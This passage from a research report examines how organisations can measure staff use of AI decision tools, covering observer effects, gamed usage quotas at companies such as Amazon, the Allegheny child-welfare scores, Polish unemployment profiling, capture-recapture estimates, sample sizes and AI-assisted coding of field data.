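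The most useful countermeasure is to compare logs from observed and unobserved shifts, because this measures reactivity instead of assuming it has gone. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* reports such a comparison from an intensive care unit in São Paulo. In one phase, human observers recorded compliance of 64.7% while an electronic system recorded 70.6%. When no observer was present, the system recorded 40.3%. The 6-point gap between the first two figures reflects the difference between a person and a device. The 30-point gap between the last two is a rough estimate of reactivity, since the unobserved figure came from an enhanced version of the system and included nights, when the work may differ.

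A fairer comparison also allows for changes that have nothing to do with the observer. In this invented example, an insurer counts how often clerks change an entry after seeing the AI tool's output:

| Group | Week before | Week of observation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks with an observer | 36 of 400 claims (9%) | 12 of 400 claims (3%) | −6 points |
| Clerks without an observer | 32 of 400 claims (8%) | 28 of 400 claims (7%) | −1 point |

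The estimated effect of the observer is −6 − (−1) = −5 percentage points, so an observer who reported the 3% she saw would understate the usual rate considerably. Even with 1,600 claims, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −9.9 to −0.1 points, and it would be wider if each clerk's claims tend to be alike. *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, a study in an intensive care unit with Wi-Fi-enabled dispensers, got a statistically significant result from only ten observation periods in five weeks. Detecting a smaller or rarer change would take many more periods.

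The calculation covers only acts the software logs, so it would miss any extra informal checks clerks make when someone is watching. The insurer also needs to look at which claims clerks handle in each week, because the two weeks are not comparable if clerks leave awkward claims until the observer has gone.

### Counts that become targets

Counting what people do changes their behavior most when their pay or appraisal depends on the count. Gong, Hou and colleagues provide the best-documented case in *When Less Is More* (2026), because they could read every query that staff submitted. A large medical-device company in China gave its non-production staff an AI assistant in March 2025. Only 14.8% tried it in the first month. The company then required about 5,000 employees to submit at least 200 queries a month. Employees who fell short received a warning the first time and a fine of 200 yuan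 (about 2% of average monthly pay) for repeated failures.

The rule brought people to the tool, and 31.2% of employees used it for the first time in April. But 12% of active users submitted exactly 200 queries, 95% submitted no more than 220, and activity surged as the monthly deadline approached. Gong and colleagues classified 31% of queries as exact repeats or as personal or off-task. A language model sorted the queries by topic, and its labels agreed well with human annotators' labels.

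A later change to the target makes gaming the better explanation for much of the 31%, although some repeats may have been honest attempts to get a better answer, and some people would have asked personal questions without a quota. In July, headquarters halved the target after complaints, but branches adopted the change at different times, and 15 still enforced the old target in December. Gong and colleagues compared branches that had switched with those that had not. The lower target reduced usage by 29 queries per employee per month, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of the drop. Useful queries hardly changed. Monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%, perhaps because staff had more time for customers.

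The branches did not switch at random, although their sales had followed similar trends beforehand. The 31% may also understate padding, since a reworded repeat or a needless question about work would be counted as genuine. Headquarters lowered the target without first looking at the queries, so it did not know how much of the recorded use was padding.

The evidence from American technology companies is thinner. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Amazon employees ran an internal AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a leaderboard that ranked them by tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. Amazon had told staff that the figures would not affect their performance reviews, but several employees doubted it. The Decoder adds that Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week.

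Amazon later shut the leaderboard down, citing success as the reason. According to HCAMag's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'*, a senior vice-president told staff that the company had created the ranking with "good intentions". But some employees admitted anonymously to 404 Media that they had cheated, one of them after managers complained that the employee used AI too little. These admissions show that some people inflated their figures, but not how many.

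An employee at Meta built a leaderboard that showed the top 250 users and awarded titles such as "Token Legend" (Fortune, 2026). Roytburg reports total usage of more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. This total does not separate padding from real work, and one engineer running several AI agents can legitimately use a great many tokens.

In all these cases, staff gamed the usage count, so it didn't matter what the tool answered. Appraising staff by their override rate could also encourage them to game the inputs. Suppose a clerk disagrees with the AI tool on 10 of every 100 claims, and her manager wants no more than five overrides. She can record five and, for the other five, either accept recommendations she thinks are wrong or change an entry until the tool agrees with her. Her override rate halves, though she disagrees with the tool as often as before. If the manager instead treats overrides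 as a sign of vigilance, the clerk can record a few on claims where the decision hardly matters.

An organisation that wants its logs to reflect how people actually work should therefore keep them out of performance appraisals. Amazon's experience suggests that promising to do so is not enough if managers can still see the numbers. It would be safer to give named records only to researchers and show managers totals for large groups.

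### Consent and protection

Aviation audits protect pilots through confidentiality, a promise not to punish them and the right to refuse an observer. The FAA advises observers to carry copies of the letter that sets out these terms, in case a crew has questions. If pilots doubt that the airline will be objective, it can hire an outside analyst. However, the right to refuse may leave the most uncomfortable crews out of the sample.

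Patients and clients are in a weaker position, and an operator's consent does not cover them. An observer on a telephone advice line hears the caller's symptoms, and the families whose reports the Douglas County teams discussed were not at the meetings. Where possible, the organisation should tell these people about the observer in advance, let them refuse without losing any service, and keep their details out of the notes. A caller with chest pain cannot reasonably weigh up a research request, so a study of such calls needs independent ethical approval and a rule for when the observer must leave the call.

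The EU's AI Act will add some legal duties for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out what deployers, the organisations that use such systems, must do:

- **Workers:** employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace.
- **Logs:** deployers must keep the logs that the system generates automatically, as far as they control them, for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.
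- **Clients:** deployers must tell people when certain high-risk systems make decisions about them or assist in making them.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include managing workers and deciding on public benefits. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

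Even then, the Act will not guarantee a useful record of how staff rely on the system, because it requires organisations to keep only what the system logs, and most systems do not log the operator's judgement before seeing the AI's output. The duty to inform covers the AI system, so a notice that a scoring tool is in use would not tell staff that a researcher is analysing their clicks. National laws and collective agreements can go further, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

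Other EU rules cover parts of the gap. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to adopt the Platform Work Directive. The directive gives people who work through apps a right to information about automated systems and to human review of significant decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, point out that none of this directive, the AI Act and the EU's data protection law covers every such tool in conventional jobs. The European Commission hoped to adopt a related proposal, the Quality Jobs Act, in early December 2026.

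Data protection law also lets workers request the records an employer holds about them, a right that Uber drivers have used. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a European Trade Union Institute study arguing that the Commission's proposed changes would weaken workers' data rights.

### The dispute over covert and continuous monitoring

Supporters of continuous monitoring can point out that human observers see very little. In *Hand hygiene compliance rates*, human audits recorded an average of 255 opportunities to clean hands per quarter, while an automated system recorded 147,308. The audits also overstated compliance on a surgical ward by more than 30 percentage points. Covert observers find similar gaps. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* cites earlier studies in which open observation gave rates 7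 to 16 points higher than covert observation before 2009, and 30 to 34 points higher after a new standard came in. A covert observer can also notice when an operator uses a calculator or asks a colleague a question, which a log can't capture.

Critics object that monitoring reduces trust. Pannini and Benassi (2026), in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, report that 81.3% of respondents in UK telecoms and finance call centres faced constant voice recording, typically with software that rates the emotion in a call. Workers described unexplained drops in their scores and feared penalties for their accents. Union representatives said the scores could change variable pay by up to 40%. Workers felt less negative where they could challenge a score and managers could correct it. The effect on pay probably explains much of the distrust, so a research log with no consequences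 for staff should provoke less of it, if they believe it has none.

Monitoring can also lead people to postpone the behaviour it is meant to record, or to do it elsewhere. *Impact of observing hand hygiene in practice and research* warns that health workers may defer or avoid tasks that require clean hands while an auditor is nearby. Recorded compliance then looks good even though patients are waiting for care. Staff cannot wait for continuous logging to end, but they can move their work to tools that are not logged. A clerk who knows that the office software records every query can ask a chatbot on her own phone instead, where her employer has no control over customers' data.

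Covert observation is harder to justify for AI tools than for hand hygiene, because the tool's software can record shifts when no observer is present. Covert observation would mostly add conversations, phone calls and paper notes, and secretly recording those also captures colleagues and clients who have not consented. Staff who found out would have little reason to be frank with the next interviewer. An announced log that line managers cannot search provides most of the extra data with less damage to trust, and short periods of open observation can cover some of what happens away from the screen.

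## What different methods find in the same workplace

A method's own results seldom show how much it misses. Researchers can learn more by applying several methods to the same work and comparing the results. Hospitals are a good example because they have long counted medication errors in several ways.

### Medication errors and drug harm

Flynn and colleagues (2002) compared three methods of detecting medication errors in 36 American hospitals and nursing facilities. Observers watched staff give patients 2,556 doses and compared each dose with the prescriber's order. Reviewers checked the patients' charts and the facilities' incident reports for errors in the same doses. A pharmacist independently confirmed 457 errors.

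| Method | Errors found | Share of the 457 | Cost per dose | Cost per error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 300 | 66% | $4.82 | About $41 |
| Chart review | 17 | 4% | $0.63 | About $95 |
| Incident reports | 1 | 0.2% | – | – |

Chart review cost about an eighth as much per dose as observation, but it found so few errors that it cost more than twice as much per error found.

The charts showed few errors because the person who makes a mistake usually also writes the record. A nurse who gives the wrong dose without noticing will record the right one. An incident report also requires someone to notice the error, and then to choose to report it. The Institute of Medicine's *Preventing Medication Errors* (2007) attributes low reporting to time pressure, fear of punishment and the belief that reports achieve nothing. Hospitals that promise not to punish staff receive more reports,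 but still far fewer than there are errors.

Jha and colleagues (1998) looked for harm instead of errors. For eight months they tracked adverse drug events (injuries from medicines) among patients in nine units of one hospital. A computer program raised an alert when a patient's data, such as an order for the opioid antidote naloxone, suggested harm, and a reviewer then checked the patient's record. Other reviewers read charts without knowing what the program had found, and the researchers encouraged nurses and pharmacists to report events.

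The three methods together found 617 events. Chart review found 398 of them (65%), the computer program 275 (45%) and voluntary reports 23 (4%). Chart review took 55 hours of staff time a week, compared with 11 for the computer program and 5 for the reports.

Only 76 events, or 12% of the total, appeared in both the chart review and the computer search. The overlap was small because the two methods rely on different evidence. A program can easily detect an antidote order or an abnormal blood test, but a patient's confusion after starting a new drug may appear only as a sentence in a nurse's notes. Chart review and the computer program together found 597 different events, but they missed 20 of the 23 that were reported voluntarily.

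Chart review did far better in Jha's study than in Flynn's, partly because harm often appears in the chart as a symptom, a test result or a treatment, while a wrongly given dose may not appear at all. The percentages also have different denominators, since Flynn's 4% is a share of the errors that a pharmacist independently confirmed, while Jha's 65% is a share of the events that at least one of the three methods found. If all three methods missed many other events, chart review found a smaller share of the true total.

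The choice of method can greatly change a reported rate. The Institute of Medicine cites five studies of prescribing errors in hospitals, with rates from 12.3 to 1,400 per 1,000 admissions. The studies defined errors differently, which explains part of the range, but the highest rate came from the most thorough search. *Monitoring Preventable Adverse Events and Near Misses* (2022) compared record review, incident reports and daily safety briefings in a single hospital and found that the number and type of events identified depended on the method.

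Silent non-use of an AI tool is more like a wrongly given dose than an injury, because the operator's own actions produce the record, and that record may look normal.

### A fault in Allegheny County's risk scores

Researchers have studied one AI tool, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, through both records and fieldwork. Since August 2016 it has helped staff on a child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports to investigate. For each child in a report, statistical models estimate the risks of another report and of removal from the home. Staff see the highest result as a score from 1 to 20. If any child's removal score is 18 or more, the software labels the report a "mandatory screen-in", and staff need a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

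After the launch, the county discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so a family with a long history could appear to have little or none. Most scores were correct or nearly so, but some were much too low or too high. Researchers could not ethically have planted such errors in real child abuse reports, so the fault gave them a rare opportunity.

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the score that staff should have seen for each report and compared it with the score shown on screen. They left out reports that had no score, that the county was legally required to investigate, or that concerned families already under investigation. That left 11,802 reports in which staff had a real choice.

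The researchers first checked whether the tool had changed decisions at all. Staff still investigated about 45% of all reports, probably because the county investigated as many as it had staff for. But among reports that deserved the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% before the launch to 71% afterwards. The increase began in the month of the launch, and the researchers knew of no other policy change at that time.

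They then looked at the faulty scores. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Staff investigated reports that deserved the mandatory label about equally often whatever the screen showed, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

Staff responded less consistently to scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports that showed the mandatory label and 57% of those that showed it by mistake. Below the highest band, they did not clearly discount inflated scores.

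The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile. In the band from 11 to 15, more than half of the investigated reports with scores that were too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others. According to later fieldwork, the caseworkers who visited the families and decided on services did not see the score, so they were probably not just following it.

Either an informal check or silent non-use would explain these results. A call screener might notice that a score of 12 did not fit the family's history and correct for it. If a screener instead read the history and decided without considering the score, their decisions would also match the correct score more closely than the faulty one, because the correct score reflects that history. The change after the launch shows that the tool influenced some decisions, but the records cannot show which explanation applies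 to a particular report.

### The same tool seen at the hotline

*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes two visits to the hotline, made when the tool had been in use for about five years. The researchers spent roughly 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. Most of the work they saw did not involve the tool. Of 32 calls, only seven led to a recommendation that used it. Two supervisors made another 14 decisions with it in an hour and a half.

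The researchers learned of several practices that would be invisible or ambiguous in the county's decision records:

| Practice | What staff did | What a decision record might contain |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing the score | Read the family's history and bet informally on the score before seeing it | Nothing |
| Comparison runs | Left a relative out, ran the tool, then added the relative and ran it again | Two runs with different inputs, if the software keeps both |
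| Caution with allegations | Avoided entering allegation types that might raise the score unfairly | An ordinary entry |
| Agreement under pressure | Followed a high score against their own judgement | A decision that matches the score |
| Disregard of middle scores | Decided without using scores between about 10 and 14 | A score and a decision |

Staff used the comparison runs to learn how the tool worked, though the runs look like attempts to manipulate its inputs. The county had deliberately told staff little about the tool because it feared such manipulation.

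The caution in entering allegations comes closer to gaming. One worker, who believed that the type of allegation affected the score, did not want "to go super crazy on allegations". This is one person's account, so it shows that the practice was possible but not how common it was. Staff also had limited room to alter inputs, because the tool read most of them from saved records.

Staff sometimes agreed with the mandatory label under pressure, which affects how the decision records should be read. They knew that an analytics team discussed how often staff overrode the label at monthly meetings, and some felt they had exceeded an unspoken limit. One said that "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Staff also had to justify each override in writing, which they found tedious. When they gave in, they relied on the score without trusting it.

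Observation also corrected what people said in interviews. One screener said the tool had never changed their recommendation. The researchers then watched the same person switch from closing a report to investigating it after seeing a high score. The score was below the mandatory level, but the screener explained, "I have to recommend it". The interview alone would have suggested that the tool did not influence this screener, and the final record would have shown only that the screener and the tool agreed.

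The fieldwork helps explain how staff could have compensated for the earlier fault. Screeners researched a family's history before they ran the tool, so they could have seen records the faulty queries had turned into zeros. They also had information the model lacked. In one case, they believed the score was high because it included a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. Kawakami and colleagues see such examples as support for the idea that staff cross-check the scores. The support is indirect because the visits took place years after the fault, and the county had changed the model by then.

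The decision records show a pattern that the fieldwork could not. An observer at the next desk in 2017 would not have known that a displayed score of 12 should have been 18, and 21 decisions are too few to compare rates across score bands. The two studies also differ on how freely staff disagreed with the tool. In the records, staff closed about a third of the reports that displayed the mandatory label. In the later interviews, staff believed they disagreed less often than they used to. Both could be true if pressure had grown or staff had given up arguing, and the county could test this by calculating the override rate for each year.

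Staff in Allegheny County said middle scores were hard to interpret without knowing what had produced them. Eiermann and colleagues also saw caseworkers in Douglas County disregard middle scores.

### Poland's profiling of the unemployed

Staff in Polish employment offices entered most of the inputs themselves, whereas staff in Allegheny County could change few of them. From 2014 to 2019, every public employment office in Poland used a computerised questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three profiles. The system was much simpler than a modern AI tool. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska) explains that it gave each of 24 answers between 0 and 8 points and added them up. A total above 22 put someone in the second profile, and a total above 59 in the third.

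The result affected what help the client could get. People in the second profile could apply for the widest range of help, such as training and subsidised jobs. In practice, the third profile excluded people from most of this help, though they got free health insurance without having to look for work.

Eight answers came from registration data. A client counsellor filled in the other 16 after an interview, without showing the client the possible answers or the counsellor's choices. The software then suggested a profile, which the counsellor could change.

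Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* cites official figures showing that counsellors changed only 0.58% of the results. Anyone who changed a result had to justify it in writing, and the software warned that it registered all changes, so the low rate may not mean that counsellors agreed with the system more than 99% of the time. Nearly half of the counsellors (49.3%) had changed a profile at least once, so many of them knew how and were willing to do it occasionally. This is compatible with the 0.58% rate, because in 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor, which works out to between one and two changes each.

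The field accounts describe counsellors using much more discretion when they entered answers. Some skipped questions when they thought they already knew the answer. Others had to choose from a list that did not include the client's circumstances. For example, homelessness was not among the listed obstacles to finding work. One counsellor selected "too much competition" if employers were rejecting a client who had no registered address, and "lack of job search skills and self-presentation" if the problem was hygiene.

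These entries distorted the record but were not necessarily input gaming, because a counsellor may have wanted the closest available answer. Some counsellors were clearly aiming for a particular result when they made sure that a homeless client ended up in the third profile whatever the score. If they did this by changing the suggested profile, the change would appear among the 0.58%, but choosing different answers to get the same result would be input gaming and would leave no override.

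Under the scoring rules, changing one answer could be enough to change the profile the software suggested. Suppose a client has 57 points and has registered mainly for help in finding work, an answer worth 0 points. If the counsellor instead enters health insurance as the main reason, the client gets 4 more points, for a total of 61, and the software itself suggests the third profile. The ministry tried to keep the points secret, so a counsellor might have had to learn such effects by experience.

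A later article by the same researchers, *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022), supports the view that the override rate was misleading. It found that counsellors were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to override it, and that they had ways of working around it without openly correcting it. The researchers attribute the reluctance partly to policy and to conditions in the offices.

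The system's data partly support the accounts of skipped questions. In December 2014 the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each of the 16 questions. In 2015, 69% of interviews took no more than four minutes. A counsellor could hardly have asked and discussed every question in that time.

None of this evidence shows how often counsellors chose an answer to obtain a particular profile. The offices could have checked by having someone else re-enter a sample of recorded interviews or by looking for an unusual number of totals on either side of 59.

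### Estimating what every method missed

When two methods look for the same cases, researchers can use the overlap in what they find to estimate how many cases both missed. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking and releasing one catch and then checking what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose an insurer wants to know how many informal checks its clerks made in a week. An observer records 40 and a diary study records 30. By comparing claim numbers and times, the researchers find that 12 checks appear in both. The diaries therefore caught 12 of the observer's 40 checks, or 30%. If they caught 30% of all checks, and that came to 30 checks, the total must be 100. As a formula, with n₁ and n₂ as the two counts, m as the overlap and N as the estimated total:

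N = (n₁ × n₂) / m = (40 × 30) / 12 = 100

The two methods found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different checks, so by this estimate both missed another 42. The estimate is imprecise because the overlap is only 12, and the 95% confidence interval for the total number of checks runs from about 65 to 130.

The calculation also requires correct matching. If the researchers missed three of the 12 shared checks because a clerk wrote down the wrong time, the overlap would fall to nine and the estimate would rise to 133. False alarms also inflate the estimate, since an event that never happened is unlikely to appear in both sources.

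The most difficult requirement is independence. The chance that the diary includes a check must not depend on whether the observer saw it. In real workplaces it often does, because some behaviour is easier to catch by any method. Suppose the clerks made another 100 checks that they hid from the observer and left out of the diary. The counts would still be 40, 30 and 12, and the estimate would still be 100 although the true total was 200, because the formula estimates only the cases that the methods had some chance of finding.

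Dependence can also push the estimate too high. Suppose the clerks make 100 checks, 50 by phone and 50 by opening an old file on the computer. The observer notices 40 of them, 35 phone calls and 5 file checks. The software log records 30 of the file checks and none of the calls. If 3 file checks appear in both sources, the formula gives (40 × 30) / 3 = 400, four times the true number.

Researchers can reduce this error by estimating each kind of check separately. For the file checks, the calculation gives (5 × 30) / 3 = 50, which is correct. They cannot estimate the number of phone calls this way because the log cannot detect them, so they would need another method that could, such as phone records.

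Applying the formula to the chart review and computer search in the drug study by Jha and colleagues gives (398 × 275) / 76, or about 1,440 events, more than twice the 617 that the study found. But the two methods were suited to different kinds of harm, as in the example of calls and files, so 1,440 may be too high. The low overlap is good evidence that the methods missed many events, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how many.

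A study's procedure can also make the two searches dependent. An observer who reads the log each morning and then watches the clerks it flags will find many of the same cases, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Researchers should keep the two searches separate until both are complete, as Jha and colleagues did with chart review and the computer search.

Fear of punishment is likely to make operators hide input gaming from observers and interviewers and leave it out of diaries, so an estimate that combines any two of these methods is best read as a minimum. Researchers cannot combine the two Allegheny studies in this way because the studies covered different decisions, years apart.

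### What each method catches

In the table below, "measured" means researchers can record the act itself, "inferred" means they deduce it from other evidence, and "unknown" means existing results give no sound basis for a judgement. Self-reports count as inferred because an operator's account may be wrong. Input gaming can only be inferred or unknown, because it depends on the operator's reason for choosing an entry as well as on the entry itself.

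| Method | Silent non-use | Informal check | Input gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadowing and recorded meetings | Measured if the operator decides aloud before seeing the output; otherwise inferred | Measured if visible or audible | Inferred from remarks and changed entries |
| Observation audits | Unknown for AI advice; airline audits covered other automation | Unknown for AI advice | Unknown for AI advice |
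| Ordinary logs | Unknown | Inferred, weakly, from delays | Inferred from changed entries and reruns, if the software keeps them |
| Logs with a first judgement | Inferred from how seldom operators switch | Inferred from the sources they open | Inferred from changes that restore the first judgement |
| Records from a period of faulty outputs | Inferred, but hard to separate from a check | Inferred, but hard to separate from non-use | Unknown |
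| Planted cases | Inferred from answers to right and wrong advice | Inferred from the same answers | Unknown |
| Randomly withheld outputs | Inferred if decisions do not change | Unknown | Unknown |
| Re-entered inputs and threshold tests | Unknown | Unknown | Inferred from one-sided differences or a pile-up of scores |
| Surveys | Inferred from admissions | Inferred, if operators recognise the habit as a check | Inferred, and probably too low where it is risky to admit |
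| Diaries | Inferred from entries about single cases | Inferred, best with random prompts | Inferred from entries that operators dare to write |
| Interviews | Inferred from accounts of particular cases | Inferred, but routine habits are easy to omit | Inferred from accounts of how colleagues steer the tool |

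## Costs, sample sizes and the choice of methods

Few organisations can afford all these methods. To choose among them, an organisation needs to know what each one costs and how many cases it has to cover before the failure to observe a behaviour is meaningful evidence that the behaviour is rare.

### What each method consumes

Hours are easier to compare than money because pay varies so much between workplaces. The table lists each method's main costs and one figure for planning. Figures marked "estimate" are rough guesses that an organisation should replace with its own.

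| Method | Main costs | Planning figure |
|---|---|---|
| Shadowing | Observer hours, notes, analysis | About half an hour of observation per diagnosis at Urbanside, the American hospital |
| Observation audit | Training, observation, write-ups | 2–3 days of training per observer |
| Logs | Engineering, legal review, analysis | 80 hours to add new events to existing software (estimate) |
| Planted cases | Realistic cases, safeguards, operators' time | 2 hours to write and check each case (estimate) |
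| Withheld outputs | Engineering, ethical review, a large number of cases | 40 hours of engineering (estimate) |
| Surveys and diaries | Operators' time, reminders | 2 minutes per diary entry (estimate) |
| Interviews | Operators' time, transcription, coding | About 40 minutes per interview in the Brisbane hospital |

The FAA recommends that each audit observer cover 10 to 15 flights, with no more than two a day, so an audit of 150 domestic flights needs at least ten observers. Training adds the most time per flight in small audits. *Regional Airline Line Operations Safety Audit* (Eames-Brown, 2007) describes an audit of 57 flights at Regional Express, an Australian airline. Four of its pilots observed 51 of the flights, and two outside observers covered the rest. Each pilot trained for five days, a total of 20 working days, or about three hours for each flight they observed. A government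 grant helped pay for the project. Until then, cost had largely limited such audits to bigger airlines.

Researchers can easily underestimate how long analysis takes. *Large Language Models for Large-Scale, Rigorous Qualitative Analysis* (Ronaghi, Aveling and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of diabetes care with 167 interviews at 12 American health centres. One researcher took 20 hours to analyse three transcripts for four topics. Coding took 15 of those hours, or 75 minutes per topic in each transcript. At that pace, one person would have needed 93 working weeks to code every interview for all 19 topics, although a coder would probably get faster with practice.

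Legal review takes about as long for a small study as for a large one, because someone has to settle who may see the records and how staff and clients give consent. A ten-minute survey of 300 clerks uses 50 hours of their time, which may not appear in the budget. Studies can also use up goodwill. Clerks who discover an unannounced test may refuse the next interview, so a cheap study can make later ones more expensive. The number of refusals is a rough measure of lost goodwill, and the FAA treats an unreasonably high number of them as a sign that pilots do not trust the audit.

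### Cost per case and cost per behaviour found

A method can be cheap per case and expensive per finding, as chart review was in the American study of medication errors. Suppose it takes c hours to examine one case, a behaviour occurs in a share p of cases, and the method notices it with probability s. Each instance found then costs c / (p × s) hours on average. In this invented example, an observer spends 30 minutes on each case, while an analyst spends two minutes reading its log:

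| | Observer | Log review |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per case | 30 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Chance of noticing an informal check (10% of cases) | 80% | 2% |
| Cost per informal check found | 6.3 hours | 16.7 hours |
| Chance of noticing a changed entry (2% of cases) | 50% | 90% |
| Cost per changed entry found | 50 hours | 1.9 hours |

Log review costs a fifteenth as much per case as observation. But observation costs less than half as much per informal check found, because a phone call leaves almost no trace in the log. For changed entries, log review is cheaper both per case and per change found. An organisation therefore needs to decide which behaviour it is looking for before it can rank the methods. Logs also don't record why an operator changed an entry, so confirming input gaming would add the cost of an interview.

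The time spent per case also depends on the number of cases. If engineers spend 80 hours on a new log, that adds 48 minutes per case in a study of 100 cases, but about half a minute in a study of 10,000.

### How many cases to observe

If a behaviour occurs in a share p of cases and an observer notices it with probability s, each case reveals it with probability ps. The chance that n independent cases all fail to reveal it is (1 − ps)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, this must be no more than 0.05, which gives:

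n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ps)

The result, rounded up, is close to 3 / (ps). Veterinary scientists use the same rule to decide how many animals to test for a rare disease. *Important formulae for surveillance* (Sergeant, 2012) sets out its assumptions.

| Share of cases with the behaviour | Observer notices all | Observer notices half | Observer notices 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 | 99 |
| 2% | 149 | 299 | 498 |
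| 0.5% | 598 | 1,197 | 1,996 |

These samples are large enough to detect a behaviour but too small to estimate its frequency precisely. If a behaviour occurs in 2% of cases and an observer notices half of the instances, she will see three on average in 299 cases. If she sees exactly three, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.4% to 6%.

The rule treats s as known, but s seldom is. Green explains in *A new web application for determining sample size in freedom-from-disease testing* that uncertainty about a test's accuracy is likely to increase the sample it needs. Suppose an observer notices either 20% or 80% of instances, with both equally likely. Her average is still 50%, but the number of cases rises from 299 to 575 because she needs enough to succeed even if she notices only 20%.

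False alarms cause a different problem. An observer who mistakes 1% of ordinary cases for input gaming has a 95% chance of flagging at least one of 299 cases even if there is no gaming. Green handles this by concluding that a disease is present only if the number of positive tests exceeds a cut-off. In a workplace, it may be easier to ask the operator about each suspected instance.

Sergeant also notes that the standard rule suits samples of less than a tenth of all cases. If there are only 500 cases, an observer who notices everything needs to sample 130 cases instead of 149 to detect a behaviour that occurs in 2% of them.

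Watching several cases from each operator raises the total number of cases needed, because people differ in their habits. Suppose 5% of an insurer's clerks change entries in 40% of their claims and the other clerks never do, so the behaviour affects 2% of all claims. An observer who notices half the changes and watches one claim per clerk needs 299 claims, as before. Watching 15 claims per clerk would be more convenient and would give her a 96% chance of catching a clerk who changes entries. But only 5% of clerks do, so her chance of seeing the behaviour in any given clerk is 0.05 × 0.96, or 4.8%, and she needs 61 clerks and 915 claims.

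In a small department, an observer can avoid most of the risk of missing an operator who works differently by watching everyone. Suppose one of 20 operators changes entries in 40% of her cases and nobody else does. Watching 15 cases from each operator gives a 96% chance of seeing a change. Watching 30 cases from each of ten operators also covers 300 cases, but gives only about a 50% chance, because that operator may not be among the ten.

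### AI transcription and coding of field data

AI can reduce the time researchers spend on transcripts and coding, and the evidence is stronger for transcripts. In *Autoscribe* (Barrett, Wynn and colleagues, 2025), research assistants transcribed some conversations by hand and corrected software's drafts of others. A ten-minute conversation between adults took 133 minutes by hand and 38 minutes with the software, a saving of 71%. About 92% of the words in the drafts were correct. The assistants also marked when each person started and stopped speaking, so transcribing an interview without these timings should take less time with either method. The software runs on the researcher's own computer, which keeps recordings away from outside companies, but it needs a separate audio channel for each speaker.

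Most workplaces are harder to record than an interview. *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) reports a word error rate of 5.1% for automatic transcripts of American radio broadcasts, compared with 2.6% between two human transcribers. *SigmaCollab* (2025) reports 20.2% for live transcription during hands-on tasks, though with a very small speech model. In *Interaction Analysis by Humans and AI* (2025), one transcription service got 31% of characters wrong in group discussions and 17.5% in two-person conversations. These figures come from different models and measures, but they suggest a recording from a busy ward will need much more correction than an interview. A draft that drops the "not" from "I did not check it" reverses the finding, so someone should listen again to every passage the study relies on.

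AI can code text much faster than people can. *Interaction Analysis by Humans and AI* reports that GPT-4 took 8 minutes to do annotation that took people 8 to 16 hours. *LLMs in Qualitative Research* (2026) cites a study in which AI cut coding time by 81% with 80% accuracy. However, people still have to check the results, which is laborious when the behaviour is rare. If 20 of 1,000 passages describe input gaming, and the AI correctly classifies 80% of those passages and 80% of the rest, it will find 16 of the 20 and wrongly flag 196 others.

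A coder can also miss most instances and still have a high agreement rate. Hill, Dahil and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for thematic analysis in healthcare research*, compared how AI models and two human analysts coded a focus group with how an expert panel coded it. The analysts agreed with the panel on 92.7% of labels and the AI on 93.5%. But the average code applied to only 7.8% of passages, so a coder who labelled nothing would have agreed about 92% of the time. The analysts found 34% of the instances the panel found, and the AI found 30%.

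Missed instances increase the sample size needed. If an observer writes down half of all instances and a coder later picks out 34% of those from her notes, s is 0.5 × 0.34, or 0.17. Detecting a behaviour that occurs in 2% of cases then takes 880 cases instead of 299. Coders may do better with concrete acts than with themes from a focus group, and an observer who ticks a box for each act largely avoids the loss from coding notes.

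AI is a weaker coder when the label depends on what someone intended. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) asked an education expert to compare human and AI coding of teachers' messages without knowing which was which. The two did about equally well overall, with the expert preferring the human version in 51.5% of cases where they had a preference. The choice of model mattered more. The expert preferred Claude Opus 4.8 to the human coders 59% of the time, but the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 only 37%. For 15 of the 72 codes, which required coders to infer an unstated purpose, the expert endorsed human coding at least twice as often as AI coding. This was one person's judgement, but it is a reason for caution about using AI to code input gaming, which also depends on intent.

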